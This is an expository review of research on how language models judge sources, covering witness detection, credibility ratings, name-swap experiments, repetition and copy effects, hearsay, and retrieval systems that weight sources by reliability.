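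A charity's appeal for blankets and a resident's report of a flooded street can both be informative, so even a perfect score at identifying informative posts would not show that a model can tell which writer is witnessing the flood. Current models are much more capable than those three, but they need the same low false-alarm rate. In a stream like the one Fang and colleagues collected, a model that catches 90% of witnesses can wrongly flag no more than about three in every thousand other posts if half of its flags are to be correct.

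### Reading how a quoted person knows

Reporters often explain how their sources know things. For example, a reporter may write that a woman "watched from her kitchen window." If a model can find such phrases, it can judge each quoted person's proximity to the event separately instead of giving the whole article one weight.

Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested how well 13 models annotate the sources in news stories. Trained students at Santa Clara University annotated 43 stories from more than 20 American and international news publishers. They marked 645 statements that the reporter could not have included without a source. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name, title (such as "mayor") and justification, which is the text that explains why the source is in the story. This text might mention an event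 the person witnessed, their experience of the problem or their stake in the outcome.

The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each annotated every story at least three times, following instructions that the researchers had revised through 50 versions. Software then compared the results with the students' annotations, allowing for small differences in wording. The table also shows how closely two students agreed when they independently annotated the same six stories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

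| What the model had to find | Scores of the 13 models | Best model | Agreement between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced statement | 62–84% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 |
| Type of source | 88–93% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.96 |
| Name | 80–90% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.98 |
| Title | 80–89% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 |
| Justification | 28–56% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 |

The models were therefore good at identifying a source's formal standing but poor at identifying its connection with the events. An assistant that relied on them would more reliably recognise that a source was a chief of police than that a source was on the bridge when it fell.

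Even the best justification score may overstate the models' ability. Just over half of the 645 statements have no justification in the students' annotations. If the scoring gives credit for a correctly empty field, as it appears to do for titles, a program that always left the field empty would score about 51%. Only two of the 13 models scored higher.

Errors in finding statements also carry over to the later steps. Some models scored above 90% on type of source but found little more than 60% of the statements, so the later scores evidently cover only the statements a model found. If so, Claude 4 Sonnet got both the statement and its justification right about 43% of the time (0.77 × 0.56), and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 37%.

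These scores are averages across all types of source. Named people account for 60% of the statements, organisations for 17%, documents for 11%, unnamed groups for 9%, and anonymous sources and unnamed individuals for the rest. A model could therefore score well overall but poorly on the rarer types, and the examples that Vincent and colleagues give suggest that groups and documents do cause problems.

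In a story about voting rights, three models missed a sentence in which several unnamed people said the arrests had confused them. The same three failed to identify a sentence in which Kathy Wilcot, a member of the University of Nebraska's governing board, stressed that she was speaking as an individual, not for the university. Two found nothing, and one returned a different sentence about her. An assistant that misses such a disclaimer could report a private opinion as the university's position and give it the weight of an official source.

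In another example, a *New York Times* story says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about a research paper. The reporter gives the claim's whole provenance in one clause, which attributes it to an email that Altman wrote to colleagues and that the newspaper had seen. The researchers had told the models to record text of this kind, but all three models in the example left the field empty.

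Other failures are more debatable. The voting-rights story also quotes a man named King, who had recently come off probation. The students chose a passage about his first chance to vote as the justification, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet described him as a "former felon who had his voting rights restored". Vincent and colleagues count this as an error, although a reader can see from it why King is worth quoting. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from disagreement over which passage is best, and the students also agreed with each other least on this element.

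The scores are also out of date. The newest of the 13 models, GPT-5, appeared in August 2025, and the researchers generally ran the tests with reasoning switched off. Current models would very likely do better. A high score would still show only that a model can find a stated reason for believing somebody, not that the reason is true, since whoever writes a page can invent a witness.

### A benchmark for prominence

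In AuthorityBench, from March 2026, the labels record prominence. Yao and colleagues took the 10,000 domains from a collection of Chinese web searches and divided them by PageRank into levels from 0 to 9. They asked five open-weight models about the domains in three ways:

- The model scores one domain at a time from 0 to 9.
- It compares two domains, either by choosing one or by scoring both.
- It ranks a list or scores every domain on it. The main version has ten domains, one from each level.

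The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model's order matches the labels exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. In the table, "pairs" and "lists" mean the versions in which the model gave scores.

| Model | One at a time | Pairs | Lists | Lists with page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
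| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Most of these correlations are high, considering that the models were given only a domain name. The models must have learned in training which sites are important, and the larger Qwen models had learned more. Comparing pairs gave the best result overall, but it takes many more model calls than scoring a list, so Yao and colleagues recommend lists for practical use.

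Adding page text made the list results much worse. The researchers suggest that several long extracts distract a model and draw its attention to style. The labels may also explain the drop, because they are based on PageRank and text can improve the score only if it reveals how prominent the site is.

The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that text consistently harms the judgments. Text made little difference when the two larger Qwen models scored domains one at a time, but it helped a great deal when they compared domains no more than two levels apart. Qwen3-32B chose the higher-ranked domain in 37% of these close pairs without text and in 73% with it. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the result without text is strangely low. Ties could explain low accuracy when a model gives scores, but here it had to choose one of the two domains.

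The models did even better on some of the named entities. Their best correlations were about 0.9 for basketball players and films, but only 0.53 for songs. The instructions defined an entity's authority as its public recognition, fame or historical significance, and the labels were counts of the Wikipedia editions that covered it. This part of the benchmark therefore tests whether models know who and what is famous.

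For domains, Yao and colleagues asked the models to consider credibility, professionalism, official certification or public recognition, but marked the answers against a measure based on links. A model could therefore lose marks for following the instructions well.

The 378 government domains had an average PageRank level of 5.7, but Qwen3-14B gave them an average of 9.0. The education department of Xinjiang, in western China, has a level of 2, and Qwen3-32B gave it 9. The benchmark treats this as an error of seven levels, but 9 is a good rating if the aim is to identify who holds the region's school records. The 34 social media domains had an average level of 6.0, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would on average rate social media slightly above government.

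Yao and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a local government site may have few incoming links and still be "the definitive authority within its domain", and that PageRank is slow to register new sources and can miss the authority of a source on a particular topic, such as a respected academic blog. These are reasons not to treat a high score as evidence that a model recognises proximity. Where a model departs from the labels, its output may reflect official standing that the labels leave out.

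An official source still may not be close to the event. If a model rates every government domain 9, its ratings give no basis for choosing between the council and the fire service on any question about the warehouse.

### Keeping the pages that a model rates highly

AuthorityBench's filtering test has 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can effectively prevent heart disease and cancer. A model scored the ten pages collected for each question, and the system then wrote its answer from the top one, three or five. Yao and colleagues compared scoring by relevance (how well a page matched the question), usefulness (how much it would help in giving a correct answer) and authority (judged only from the page's web address). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system kept three pages.

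| Model | All ten pages | Top three by relevance | Top three by usefulness | Top three by authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

The largest gain came when Qwen3-14B kept only the page it rated most authoritative, which raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%, or 22 more correct answers. With 120 questions, chance could move a score by about nine points in either direction, but filtering by authority helped all five models. Filtering by relevance made four of the five worse when they kept three pages, which is consistent with the problem with the arson post.

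These results are good evidence that a model's knowledge of websites can improve its answers, but much weaker evidence about why. The researchers chose subjects on which obscure websites often give plausible but wrong answers, and mixed pages of high and low PageRank. On such subjects, prominent websites also tend to have more expertise, so the test can't separate the effects of prominence and expertise.

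It doesn't establish that popularity helped, either, because the filter used the models' own ratings, which favour government and university sites much more than PageRank does. Testing a filter based directly on PageRank would have been informative. If it had done worse, that would have shown that the improvement came partly from what the models knew about institutions.

The authority filter also did not take the question into account. A system that kept only the top page about the warehouse might lose the council's list of closed roads every time, leaving no page to show that anything was missing. Keeping five pages would be safer, and in this test it lowered accuracy only slightly, with Qwen3-14B still answering 73.3% of the questions correctly.

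### Rating news outlets

Professional ratings of news outlets come closer to measuring credibility than link counts do, but they still give an outlet the same weight whatever the question. Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check have people examine an outlet's record, including whether it publishes false claims.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings.

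The difference between those figures matters to anyone who plans to average several models' ratings. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement resembles that of websites that have copied one report. Yang and Menczer also found a political slant in the ratings. All nine models favoured liberal American sources by default, and telling a model to take a partisan role pushed its ratings strongly towards that side.

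Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Declining is the better response, but it leaves local outlets, which most need the help, without a rating. A model has presumably read a great deal about the national news site and very little about the local paper whose reporter is at the scene. If a system treats "unknown" as "low", it penalises outlets for being little known. A separate grade for sources that nobody can judge, as in the Admiralty system, would avoid this.

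A model can also reach the same rating as an expert for different reasons. Loru and colleagues, in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compared six models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had models and non-experts follow the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and explaining a verdict. The models' ratings often matched the experts', but their criteria differed from those of the human participants. The researchers concluded that the models may rely on associations between words, and that they tend to mistake the form of a text for its reliability. Such a model might rate familiar outlets accurately and still give a high rating to an unreliable site written like a newspaper.

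## Experiments that change only the named source

A model that rates outlets accurately may still not use those ratings when it writes an answer. AuthorityBench's filtering test couldn't separate the effect of a site's name from the effect of its text. Other researchers keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it, so any change in the answer must come from the name.

### A registry against a username

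Schuster and colleagues used fictional entities so that no model could know the right answer from its training. They took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset, each with a table of attributes such as height or date of birth. They changed one attribute at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of tables that each differ in a single value. In one pair, the first table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gives it as 14 August 1987. Without sources, the models picked the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so it was about as plausible to them as the original.

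The sources were also invented, and included public bodies (the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers with typical American titles and fictional towns, people with common names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two tables and a question with two possible answers, then recorded the probability it assigned to each.

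Their measure of preference is a subtraction:

*source preference = probability of an answer with the sources named − probability of the same answer without them*

In an invented example, a model tends to choose whichever table comes first. It gives the first table's date a probability of 60% when neither table has a source. This rises by 18 points, to 78%, when the first table comes from the registry and the second from a social media account. When the registry's table comes second, the probability of its date rises by 22 points, from 40% without sources to 62%. The average preference for the registry is 20 points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes most of the effect of position, and averaging over both orders balances what is left.

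The measure records how far a name moves the probabilities, not how often it changes the answer. A rise from 20% to 45% counts as a strong preference, but the model would still choose the other answer.

### Official, popular and local sources

The models largely ranked government bodies first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The order persisted under different instructions and answer labels. All 13 models also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Even a random username helped, although it doesn't indicate how its owner could know Sarah Kim's date of birth.

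The models seem to prefer government sources for their official standing, but the preference may partly reflect the sources' proximity to the facts. Schuster and colleagues matched the type of public body to the type of entity, so facts about a person would come from a civil registry. A registry holds dates of birth but probably not hair colour, and both were among the attributes. Comparing the models' preferences on those two attributes, or replacing the registry with an unrelated body such as a fisheries ministry, would help to show whether the models favour a source because it is likely to hold the relevant record or only because it has an official name.

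All the models also favoured popular sources. The researchers gave newspapers a circulation of either 100 to 5,000 or 25,000 to 600,000, and social media accounts either fewer than 100 followers or at least 1,000. To check that the models weren't just favouring large numbers, the researchers replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

The most direct test of proximity compared a newspaper from the entity's own area with one from somewhere else. Most models preferred the local newspaper, but only slightly. This gives little support to the hope that models already favour the source nearest to the facts, though the test may understate what they can do. A local newspaper has no obvious advantage in knowing somebody's eye colour, though it has a large one in knowing whether a street is closed. The name of a town is also a weak clue, since it doesn't show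 that a reporter was present. And because the researchers tested location and circulation separately, the results don't show which one models would prefer if a small local newspaper contradicted a large distant one, as could happen with the warehouse fire.

A model that scores well on tests of rating source credibility may not follow the same ranking when it answers. When the researchers asked models directly which source was more credible, the models gave a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as their answers in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38 comparisons, or about one in five, they gave a significant preference in the opposite direction.

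Another limit is that the models had to choose between two answers. When two unsourced tables disagree, the correct response is that nobody can tell which is right. Schuster and colleagues added that option in a further test, and eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The source ranking hardly changed. Models that rarely choose this option would do badly on open questions such as the cause of the warehouse fire.

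The tables also omit much of what a real page offers, including its style, its date and any account of how the author got the information. The newest of the 13 models came out in early 2025, well before the leading models of late 2026.

### Real outlets

Experiments with real names restore some of this detail, but also bring in whatever models have learned about particular outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

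They then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the models chose one of three articles. Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices considerably, as did swapping the names between articles. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they kept choosing articles labelled with those outlets' names when the text came from right-leaning ones. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes made the preference stronger.

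The models in these tests judged quality rather than choosing between incompatible facts, but they did, without special training, give sources a weight that depended on both source and subject, *w*(*s*, *f*). When they recommended research papers, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons if the papers were about medicine, but only 19% if they were about computer vision. The effect was smaller for news outlets, which cover most subjects. Subject expertise also wouldn't help a model choose between the council and the fire service.

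A model can fail to recognise a source when its name changes form. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The handle of a town's fire service is presumably even harder to recognise, since it appears much less often in training data. A system could avoid the problem by looking up who runs an account and giving the model that organisation's full name.

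Source names can also outweigh content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that searched for products, hotels or research papers on a user's behalf. When the item that best met the user's requirements came from a source the model disfavoured, and an item that met one fewer came from a source it favoured, the model chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, it almost never did. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the preference. So did a prompt that addressed the model's specific preconceptions about the sources, which suggests that the instruction Khan and colleagues tried may have failed because it was too general.

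Similar effects appear in citations. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (2025), by Sunhao Dai and colleagues, examines political bias in the news articles that models cite. According to Schuster and colleagues, it found that political bias strongly influences which sources are selected. Also in 2025, Amin Abolghasemi and colleagues at Leiden University told three models whether a person or an AI had written each document. These labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could be biased towards documents labelled as human-written. Such a label gives very little information about provenance, because a human author may not have witnessed the events described.

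Names mattered less in an experiment by Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), reported in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news outlet had given a certain figure and asked again. They used 132 outlets, chosen so that popular ones were not always reliable. How far a model's answer moved had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its expert-rated reliability.

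Popularity was therefore about twice as strongly correlated as reliability with how far the models moved, but both correlations were weak. Popularity's correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation, and reliability's 0.03 for about 0.1%. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

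These results conflict less than they seem to. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested had no prior information about Sarah Kim, so only the source distinguished the two tables. In the other experiment, a model could compare a single claim with what it had learned in training, and most of the claims were wrong by a factor of two or three. Sources have more influence when a model has no other information about the question, which is usually the case with local news.

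In the same study, when a prompt made the models rate each outlet's reliability first, their movements correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The correlation with the experts' ratings was still only 0.09, partly because the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.41). Making a model assess the source as a separate step therefore gives the assessment more influence on the answer, which also makes errors in the assessment matter more.

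### Repetition

Repeating a claim can cancel a preference for a better source. Schuster and colleagues tested this by comparing a government table with tables from social media accounts in three arrangements. The shifts in the results table are average changes in preference, in percentage points, relative to a single social media table.

| What the model saw against the government table | Accounts making the claim | Average shift |
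|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 2 | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 1 | 30.0 |

The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, so they should have the same effect. The third contains only one account's claim, so it should have no effect. But one account appearing twice moved the models almost five times as far as two accounts sharing a table. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. In both arrangements with repeated tables, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media claim to the government's.

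The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task, worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", on 1,500 conflicts. The student saw each conflict twice, once in its plain form and once with one of the tables repeated. Training reduced this quantity:

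*loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term, which has four times the weight, trains the student to give the same answer whether or not a table appears twice. A short final stage of training used only the first term.

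The student was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources and tested with governments and social media accounts, so it had to apply the lesson to kinds of source it hadn't seen. The results are averages over seven training runs and also include a prompt telling the model to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Repetition effect before | After | Source preference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
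| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first case, the repetition effect fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In the second, the repetition effect fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government source rose. All these figures come from one small model, and part of the improvement may come from the prompt. The method also preserves the teacher's original ranking, so if the teacher trusts a government body on a subject the body knows nothing about, the student will learn to do so more consistently.

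### Copies in the news

Repeated tables are cruder than news copies, which come from different outlets and often use different words. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested these variations by asking four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown to the model | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
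|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same, with a note that all are reprints of one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with a note that all are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation and ignored the notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least swayed by copies, since the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, and it rejected or declined to judge every claim once a note identified the reports as reprints. But it accepted every false claim when three outlets worded it differently, as happens when national sites each rewrite agency copy. Its ability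 to discount copies therefore depends on being told that they are copies.

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had no information about the people and could not distinguish true claims from false ones. Greater scepticism would therefore lead them to reject more true claims as well.

Removing copies before the model sees them avoids relying on its judgement. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The figure is a minimum because their sample lacked many of the matching copies. Their text-matching program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checks whether a report contains names that an earlier one lacks, caught most such rewrites. When both tests were used on real articles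 with inserted claims, keeping one report from each group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from around 60% to 9%, and of rewritten lies to 14%. When the rewrites also contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%.

Stronger models can sometimes trace a claim back without help. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 sets of five web pages, with every page in a set ultimately relying on one weak source. In one set, all the pages give 1204 as the founding date of a fictional place called Veramoor, and the date comes from an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented 96% of such claims as established and GPT-4.1 62%, compared with 5% for OpenAI's o3 and none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Opus still accepted 96% and 92% of matched claims backed by at least two independent primary records, so they weren't simply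 rejecting everything.

Some of this success depended on the original author sounding unsure. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations between pages showed the shared origin, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus) still clearly distinguished one origin from two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored almost perfectly before, treated most of the shared-origin claims as established.

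A model can also identify a claim's provenance correctly, only for that information to be lost before the final answer. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly. When the next model received only GPT-4o's written summary, it described 76 of the claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a separate label reduced that number to three. For a search assistant that passes notes between several models, the label may matter as much as the skill of the model that reads the pages.

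### First-hand reports and hearsay

None of these experiments changes how a source learned a fact while keeping its name and popularity the same. The obvious test would give a model two conflicting accounts of an invented incident, one from someone who says they "watched it" and one from someone who says they "heard about it", and then swap those two phrases. Searches found no such experiment, though a few studies come close.

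Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the first opening moved the models' probabilities by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. The second opening moved them less in 14 of the 15, and the difference was statistically reliable in 13.

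In those 13, the discount was between about a tenth and just over a third of the movement. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points for a fact and 5.4 points less for a report, a discount of about 21%. If a false report would have left the probability unchanged, this means treating an anonymous speaker as right about 79% of the time. That may be reasonable for an everyday remark about a scene, but it would be far too high for an anonymous claim of arson. Jhang does not say what the right discount is, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader. The comparison also sets hearsay against something the model has to take as known, which is a stricter standard than an eyewitness account.

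Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open-weight models false statements in 19 styles. Appeals to an authority, such as a reference book, were among the most persuasive styles, while reports of somebody's belief ("My brother believes...") were among the least persuasive. The styles included hearsay ("I've heard that...") but not eyewitness accounts. The false statements were also about general facts, such as a country's capital, which people don't learn by witnessing an event.

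Turkish allows a neater test because its verbs often indicate how the speaker knows something. The ending *-DI* usually goes with events the speaker witnessed or is sure of, and *-mIş* with events the speaker inferred or heard about. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences that attributed news to a trusted or a less trusted source. People used *-DI* in 48.5% of sentences with a trusted source and 36.5% of those with a less trusted one. Results varied across the ten language models tested. Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people, another model shifted significantly the other way, and several produced few usable answers.

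The sources in that study show that the more trusted source can be further from what is being reported. One pair of sentences attributes news about the water supply to a text message from the municipality or to the lady next door. The researchers treated the municipality as the trusted source, and their participants agreed. The municipality certainly knows where it has cut off the water, but the neighbour may know better whether water is reaching the building, because she can check her own tap.

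Models vary widely in their ability to distinguish a witness from someone repeating a witness's account. Jiao and colleagues described chains in which a witness told a second person, who told a third, and so on for up to six steps, and asked 12 models to label how each person knew. Four made no mistakes on a simple chain. GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand, even when the researchers spelled out who had told whom. In a harder version, with more natural prose and a rival chain that named a different culprit, Sonnet, Opus and o3 never labelled hearsay as first-hand, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Haiku mislabelled 33% to 55% of relayed reports this way.

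## Trials of retrieval systems that weight their sources

A model that can tell a witness from someone repeating the witness's account still has to give the witness more influence over the answer. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to build this preference into the system instead of relying on what the model has learned about a source's name. Some systems use a numerical source weight, which can reorder the search results, count in a vote, or change how much attention the model gives a page. Others tell the model in words who published the page.

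### Multiplying relevance by a source weight

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

*score = similarity × source weight*

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested source weighting on 120 health documents. They set a weight by hand for each type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each question, the system found the 15 documents closest to it in meaning, multiplied each one's similarity score by its weight and kept the top five.

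Across ten questions, weighting the sources raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72 (from 24 of 50 places to 36). But a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so this doesn't show that the answers would have been more accurate. A better test is the number of misleading documents. The researchers had planted ten, all labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, and these filled 16 of the 50 places without weights and 14 with them. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

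Even that small gain came under easy conditions, because the metadata gave every misleading document a low weight. Misleading documents labeled as better sources were harder to keep out. The weights also had to be far apart to have much effect. On four of the questions, weights spanning a range of 0.25 raised precision only from 0.50 to 0.55, while the original range of 0.65 raised it to 0.80.

A source of unknown type got a weight of 0.35, less than an ordinary user's post. It would have to be 2.7 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed paper to rank equally. The weights did not depend on the question, and neither did Yao and colleagues' authority filter.

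### The same weights on two questions

Suppose a system applies these weights to the warehouse fire. The fire service's page now also says that its crews responded promptly, and the local newspaper quotes residents who say they waited a long time. The similarity figures are invented.

| Page | Weight | "Which crews attended?": similarity | Score | "Was the response slow?": similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
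| Fire service | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Local newspaper | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| National rewrite | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Anonymous post | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

On the first question, similarity alone would rank the national rewrite first, which gives the number of engines as "about ten". The weights correctly move the fire service's page to the top. On the second question, they usefully lower the anonymous post, but they also put the fire service's judgement of itself first.

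No fixed pair of weights solves the problem, because the fire service needs a weight about 7% higher than the local newspaper's to rank above it on the first question, but a lower weight than the newspaper's to rank below it on the second. If the fire service's weight dropped to 0.50 for the second question only, its score would be 0.40. The residents' accounts would then come first, and the official call times would still be on the list.

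### Estimating weights from agreement

Nobody can set weights by hand for every source on the web. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by comparing the sources with one another. Their method is a version of the truth-discovery loop in which a language model reads the documents:

1. Write a set of questions that check facts in the sources' documents.
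2. Have the model answer each question from one source at a time, or say that it doesn't know.
3. Replace any answer that the source's documents don't support with "I don't know", and group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Run the loop from equal weights, with a vote on each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".

A source with reliability *r* gets a weight of *Nr* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. One of the researchers' examples uses six sources to find when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* starts. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer. The first two had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92. The third had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer, which was correct, won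 the vote.

The third step matters because models often answer from their training instead of the retrieved documents. When Llama3-8B had only irrelevant documents, it declined to answer 51% of the time. The check raised this to 91%.

The system answers a question by checking sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then taking a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

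For the main tests, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from three standard sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. In the hardest version, reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly with nine sources.

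| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Weighting made no difference to the vote when one source in nine was bad, but it made a large difference once bad sources outnumbered good ones. The estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones. With seven bad sources, weighting also beat majority voting on TriviaQA (72.2% to 47.7%) and HotpotQA (55.7% to 38.2%).

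A vote could identify two reliable sources among nine because the unreliable ones rarely gave the same false answer. Each unreliable source picked one of nine false answers at random, so when two of them answered the same question, they agreed only about 10% of the time, compared with 81% for two reliable sources.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News for comparison. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, fairly close to the fact-checked figures of 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. The system judged individual claims with 95% and 93% accuracy for the politicians, but only 80% for the breaking-news account, because few other sources had covered such recent events. A fire in a small town would presumably have even less coverage to compare.

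### Learning from feedback

A system can also adjust its weights whenever a user reports that an answer was right or wrong. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, tested this with six sources, one clean and the others increasingly polluted with false text. Each source starts with ten points, then gains points after a correct answer or loses them after a wrong one, in proportion to how much its document contributed. A blockchain, which is a shared public ledger, holds the scores so that no single operator can quietly favour a source.

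The system then ranks documents by a weighted average:

*final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability*

Here the system has rescaled reliability to between 0 and 1, and α sets how much weight reliability gets. The table shows the percentage of questions from the Natural Questions dataset that two Llama models answered correctly. The system with feedback had 500 practice questions first. The ranges cover results from two ways of measuring a document's contribution.

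| Model | What each source covers | Polluted, no weights | Polluted, with feedback | Clean, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | All the questions | 30.6 | 42.7–49.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Some of the questions | 28.7 | 29.9–30.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All the questions | 37.4 | 43.3–46.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Some of the questions | 34.4 | 37.2–37.4 | 49.0 |

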